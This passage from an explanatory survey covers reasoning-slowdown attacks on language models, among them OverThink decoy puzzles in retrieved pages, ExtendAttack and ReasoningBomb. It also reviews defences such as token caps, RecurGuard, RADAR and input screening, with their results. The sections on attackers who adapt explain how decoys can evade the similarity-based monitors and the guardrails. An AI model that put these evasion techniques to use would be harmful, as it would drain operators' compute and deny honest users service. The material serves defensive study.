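| 32k | 64.3% | 49.8% |

These shares imply that a malicious request took about 16 times as long as an honest one at the 32k cap, but only 3.4 times as long at the 4k cap. A tight cap therefore removes most of the attacker's advantage. The figures are rough. The two columns should be nearly equal on a server that handles one request at a time, but they differ by up to 14.5 points, probably because the honest requests varied in length between runs.

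The legitimate requests were short factual questions, which rarely need 4,000 tokens. Hard problems need more, and an 8k-token limit cut off 95% of Qwen3.5-4B's ordinary AIME responses. Liu and colleagues note that providers therefore often allow 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the range in which the attack does the most damage.

A cap on each request also does not limit the number of requests. Wang and colleagues, who built the genetic search for broken problems, suggest limiting the tokens each user can consume, but an attacker with many accounts can get around this. Gu and colleagues describe a test of this problem in a different kind of system, where small devices pass difficult inputs to a shared server. Limits on each source did not contain an attacker with many identities. Adding a limit on total unauthenticated requests cut the 99th-percentile delay for honest users from about 1.7 seconds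 to 85 milliseconds, but it also raised the share of legitimate unauthenticated requests that the server rejected from 2.8% to 52.1%.

### Long answers that are not attacks

An operator can also treat unusual length as a sign of attack. *RecurGuard* (Aziz and Kibria, 2026) tested a token-budget filter that flags any response longer than 99% of ordinary answers to short factual questions. The filter caught every OverThink attack in the test, but it also flagged 69% of ordinary answers to HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. A second filter, for lengths far above average, flagged 80% of those answers.

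The 69% comes from applying a threshold for one kind of task to another. The same filter flagged none of the ordinary GSM8K answers or news summaries. An operator who knows a request is for code could set a higher threshold, though Aziz and Kibria did not test this. For a general assistant, a threshold high enough to allow hard problems will also miss many attacks. OverThink's general decoy added about 7,000 tokens to o1's reasoning, which is less than many models use on an ordinary AIME problem.

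### Looking for reasoning that repeats itself

Aziz and Kibria's alternative, RecurGuard, looks at the content of the trace. They observed that a model working on a decoy moves away from the user's question and keeps returning to the same puzzle. The monitor works in five steps:

1. It splits the trace into chunks of 64 words while the model is writing.
2. A small language model turns the user's question and each chunk into an embedding, here a list of 384 numbers that represents the meaning of the text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is near 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and near 0 for unrelated ones.
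3. The monitor compares each new chunk with up to 20 earlier ones. It measures what share of them are very similar and whether the new chunk widens the range of meanings covered so far.
4. It computes the chunk's progress:

   progress = similarity to the question − highest similarity to any earlier chunk

5. If all three measures cross their thresholds for three chunks in a row, it stops the generation.

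RecurGuard lets through a summary of a news article, even though the summary may have little similarity to the instruction "Summarise this article", because it keeps introducing new material. The query-drift monitor, a simpler method by the same team, lacks this safeguard because it compares only the final output with the question.

The main tests used the 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model. The attacks were OverThink, which adds a Sudoku-like decoy, and ExtendAttack, which encodes the user's question so that the model has to decode it character by character.

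| Test | Token-budget filter | Query-drift monitor | RecurGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverThink, caught | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| ExtendAttack, caught | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Factual questions, wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| HumanEval, wrongly flagged | 69% | 1% | 1% |
| GSM8K, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| News summaries, wrongly flagged | 0% | 89% | 0% |

RecurGuard caught slightly fewer attacks than the length filter, so its advantage is fewer false alarms. Most of this advantage comes from the progress measure, which on its own achieved the same 99% detection rate on OverThink and 0% false alarm rate on factual questions.

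When the monitor detected an attack, it stopped the model after roughly 650 tokens instead of 8,155, a reduction of about 92%. But Aziz and Kibria do not report whether the user then gets a correct answer. An operator would still have to provide one, perhaps by rerunning the question without the suspicious material.

The false-alarm rates are uncertain. RecurGuard raised no alarms on 150 factual questions that were not used to set the thresholds, but this is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.5%. If one query in 1,000 is an attack, that rate would mean about 25 false alarms for every attack caught. The ordinary tasks also did not include competition mathematics, where models often recheck their work at length, or genuine requests to solve a Sudoku.

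### Attackers who adapt

Aziz and Kibria then wrote decoys to get past their own monitor. One used vocabulary from the user's question and still made the output 11.9 times as long. RecurGuard caught only 21% of these attacks, and about half escaped both it and the query-drift monitor, although the token-budget filter caught 94%.

The progress measure's threshold of −0.738 helps explain this. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so a chunk whose similarity to the question is above 0.262 can never trigger the alarm, even if it repeats an earlier chunk word for word. This keeps false alarms rare, but it also lets a decoy avoid the alarm just by staying loosely on topic.

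Another version of the attack kept the extra work close to the user's task. Both monitors missed all 100 attacks, but the output was only 2.2 times as long. Aziz and Kibria see a trade-off between evading the monitors and lengthening the output, since reasoning that stays on the task tends to reach an answer. That is plausible, but the evidence is a single hand-written attack on one small model. Their proof covers only how similar a chunk must be to the question to avoid the alarm, and it sets no limit on the number of tokens. An automated search like those used in OverThink and ReasoningBomb might find an attack that produces longer output and still evades the monitors.

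ReasoningBomb's prompts pose a different problem for RecurGuard, which is designed for cases where the user's question is honest and a decoy comes from somewhere else. In ReasoningBomb, the puzzle is the user's question, so reasoning about it stays on topic.

Defences are rarely tested against attackers who adapt to them. Gu and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they reviewed had been. That slightly overstates the gap, because their survey also describes adapted attacks that defeated twelve methods of cleaning up images.

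### When the reasoning is hidden

RecurGuard needs the text of the reasoning trace. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave callers only a summary of the trace, and the monitor caught 5 of 30 attacks. For Claude Opus 4.7, the thinking text was empty, so the monitor could not run. All three attacks on that model reached the output limit, which capped their average cost at about 40 cents, compared with 0.2 cents for an ordinary query.

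The query-drift monitor caught all 30 attacks on Sonnet 4.5, but only after the model had generated the tokens. It may also do worse against the original OverThink attack, because Kumar and colleagues added instructions to their decoys that keep the puzzle out of the visible answer. This monitor can't detect an attack if the answer stays on the question.

A host can read the full trace even when its customers cannot, and it can also examine the model's internal workings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, do this with a method called RADAR, which tracks how the model divides its attention between the prompt and the generated text. It also checks whether tokens that occur in both get a similar share of attention in each. If q_P(v) is token v's share of the attention within the prompt and q_G(v) its share within the generated text, then

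similarity = 1 − ½ Σ |q_P(v) − q_G(v)|

In one distilled DeepSeek model, this measure averaged 0.81 for direct answers and 0.71 for useful reflection, but 0.12 for excessive reflection and 0.39 for endless loops. A classifier that uses these measures identified the four states correctly 89.8% of the time across five models. It also uses the number of tokens so far, so length may account for some of its accuracy.

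RADAR can detect overthinking early. In attacks that used questions with a missing premise, repetition began at token 4,447 on average, but by token 450 the classifier's estimated probability of excessive reflection or looping was at least 50%. Stopping the loops was harder. RADAR shifts the model's attention back towards its normal pattern, which lowered the average share of responses that ended in a loop from 37.0% to 27.2%. The share fell by 16 percentage points in two distilled DeepSeek models, but by only 2.4 points in Qwen3.6-27B. A host could instead end the reasoning when the classifier detects a problem.

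### Closing the reasoning from outside

Monitoring of Thought, by Zhu and colleagues, uses a second, cheaper model to limit overthinking. This monitor first checks whether the question needs any reasoning. If it does, the monitor checks the trace every 200 tokens, and the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker once the monitor rates the reasoning as sufficient.

With GPT-4o-mini as the monitor, four distilled DeepSeek models used 69% to 74% fewer tokens on MATH500 and 55% to 69% fewer on AIME 2024, and their accuracy rose slightly. Even with the monitor's cost included, the average cost per problem fell by about half.

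Zhu and colleagues tested this on ordinary problems, not on slowdown attacks. The monitor might let a model continue working on a decoy puzzle because the reasoning is not yet sufficient to answer the user. To catch the decoy, it would have to check whether the reasoning still concerns the user's task. The check is easy to change. Zhu and colleagues changed it to stop unsafe reasoning, which raised R1-32B's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 73.8% to 96.5%.

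A monitor that fails to stop an attack adds to the bill. If it rereads the whole trace at each check, then after n checks it has read

200 + 400 + … + 200n = 100n(n + 1)

tokens. A trace of 20,000 tokens takes 100 checks, so the monitor reads about a million tokens, although the price per token is lower.

*THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (Pu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how difficult the question is and sets a token budget in advance to match. It interrupts the model at least every 250 tokens to report how many tokens it has used and how many remain. If the model hasn't answered by the time the budget runs out, the software forces an answer.

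This greatly reduced wasted tokens, but QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. The smallest distilled DeepSeek model improved from 50% to 80%. All five models ended up between 79% and 81%, so the deadline seems to have mattered more than the model's ability. The method could defend against decoys if the estimate uses only the user's question, because text on a web page could not then raise the budget. It would protect less well against a malicious user, whose question is meant to look difficult.

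### Screening the input

Screening can stop an attack before the model generates anything, but when Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial or open guardrails (Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard), none flagged their decoys. In Aziz and Kibria's test, a small version of Llama Guard flagged none of 50 attack prompts. These tools check for signs such as harmful requests or strange strings of characters, and a logic puzzle next to an ordinary question has neither.

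Liu and colleagues built a stricter screen from two parts. One part measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens in the prompt. In the other part, GPT-4o judges whether the prompt seems designed to cause excessive reasoning. The screen flags a prompt if it fails either part.

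When GPT-4o read only the prompts, it flagged all of those from two older attacks, AutoDoS and Engorgio, but only 10% of OverThink's and 0.2% of ReasoningBomb's. It raised no false alarms on factual questions or AIME problems. When it also read the first 2,000 tokens of the response, it flagged 1.3% of the ReasoningBomb attacks.

Natural-looking text passes both parts. Its ordinary wording keeps the perplexity low, and the judge has to infer malicious intent from a puzzle that an honest user could also send.

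An application can clean retrieved text instead of trying to recognise an attack. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o keep only the parts relevant to the question, and separately tried paraphrasing all of the text. The table shows average reasoning tokens and accuracy on MuSR.

| Defence | General decoy | Tailored decoy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,710 tokens, 100% | no figure |
| Filtering | 3,030 tokens, 0% | 450 tokens, 30% |
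| Paraphrasing | 250 tokens, 50% | 820 tokens, 40% |

Without an attack, the model used 540 tokens and scored 60%. Under attack with no defense, it unexpectedly scored 100%. All the scores are multiples of ten, which suggests a very small test, so differences of 10 or 20 points mean little. The paper's text also gives 40% instead of 30% for filtering with tailored decoys.

Filtering failed completely against general decoys. The model still worked on the puzzle and answered no question correctly, so the filter probably kept the decoy and removed the story, perhaps because the decoys are written to look essential to the user's question. Against tailored decoys, filtering removed the extra reasoning but seems to have also removed needed information.

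Paraphrasing worked better than the paper's summary suggests. It eliminated the extra reasoning from general decoys, and the loss of accuracy may amount to one more wrong answer. The larger obstacle is cost. Inputs in the FreshQA tests averaged more than 7,000 tokens, so rewriting the retrieved text for each query would generate about as many tokens as the decoy added to o1's reasoning. An application would need to paraphrase with a much cheaper model, or store and reuse the rewritten pages.

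### The operator's own controls

Kumar and colleagues found that low reasoning effort did not protect o1. They suggest choosing the effort based on the user's question alone, but they have not tested this.

There appears to be no published test of answer forcing against a decoy or a malicious prompt. In Aziz and Kibria's experiments, where the output limit was apparently 8,192 tokens, 98% of OverThink attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model left the user without a usable answer. Forcing an answer should help by giving the user something for a few more tokens. It would not recover the tokens already spent, and if the decoy had used up the whole budget, the model would answer without having reasoned about the question. Such an answer might be good enough when the question asks for a simple fact, but not when it requires reasoning, as a murder mystery does. The answer also needs its own token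 cap, because some models continue reasoning in the answer after the trace has closed.

Banning "Wait" also seems to be untested against slowdown attacks. A ban is most likely to work against the Deadlock Attack, which other measures failed to stop but which depends on "Wait" and "But". The altered embedding might still make the model loop on other words, though. A ban is less likely to stop a decoy, which gives the model real calculations to do, most of which don't require "Wait". A permanent ban would also affect honest users, and small distilled models lost accuracy on hard problems when they could not write such words.

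### Evidence from deployed services

OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 top ten for applications built on language models. Liu and colleagues describe this as excessive use of a model that causes denial of service, poorer service or financial loss. They place reasoning attacks in this category, as do Aziz and Kibria.

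There is much less evidence of real attacks. Liu and colleagues' prompts worked in their own test on DeepSeek-R1's public web service, where two runs lasted roughly 10 and 13 minutes. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2025 news report in which DeepSeek said it had suffered "large-scale malicious attacks", but they do not link those attacks to prolonged reasoning. None of the studies of attacks and defences documents an outsider using induced overthinking against a deployed service.

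This is weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because a successful decoy leaves the answer looking normal and the extra tokens resemble those of a hard question. Operators could look for decoys by recording how many reasoning tokens the model uses when it retrieves each page. A page that adds thousands of tokens to every question, however simple, would stand out.
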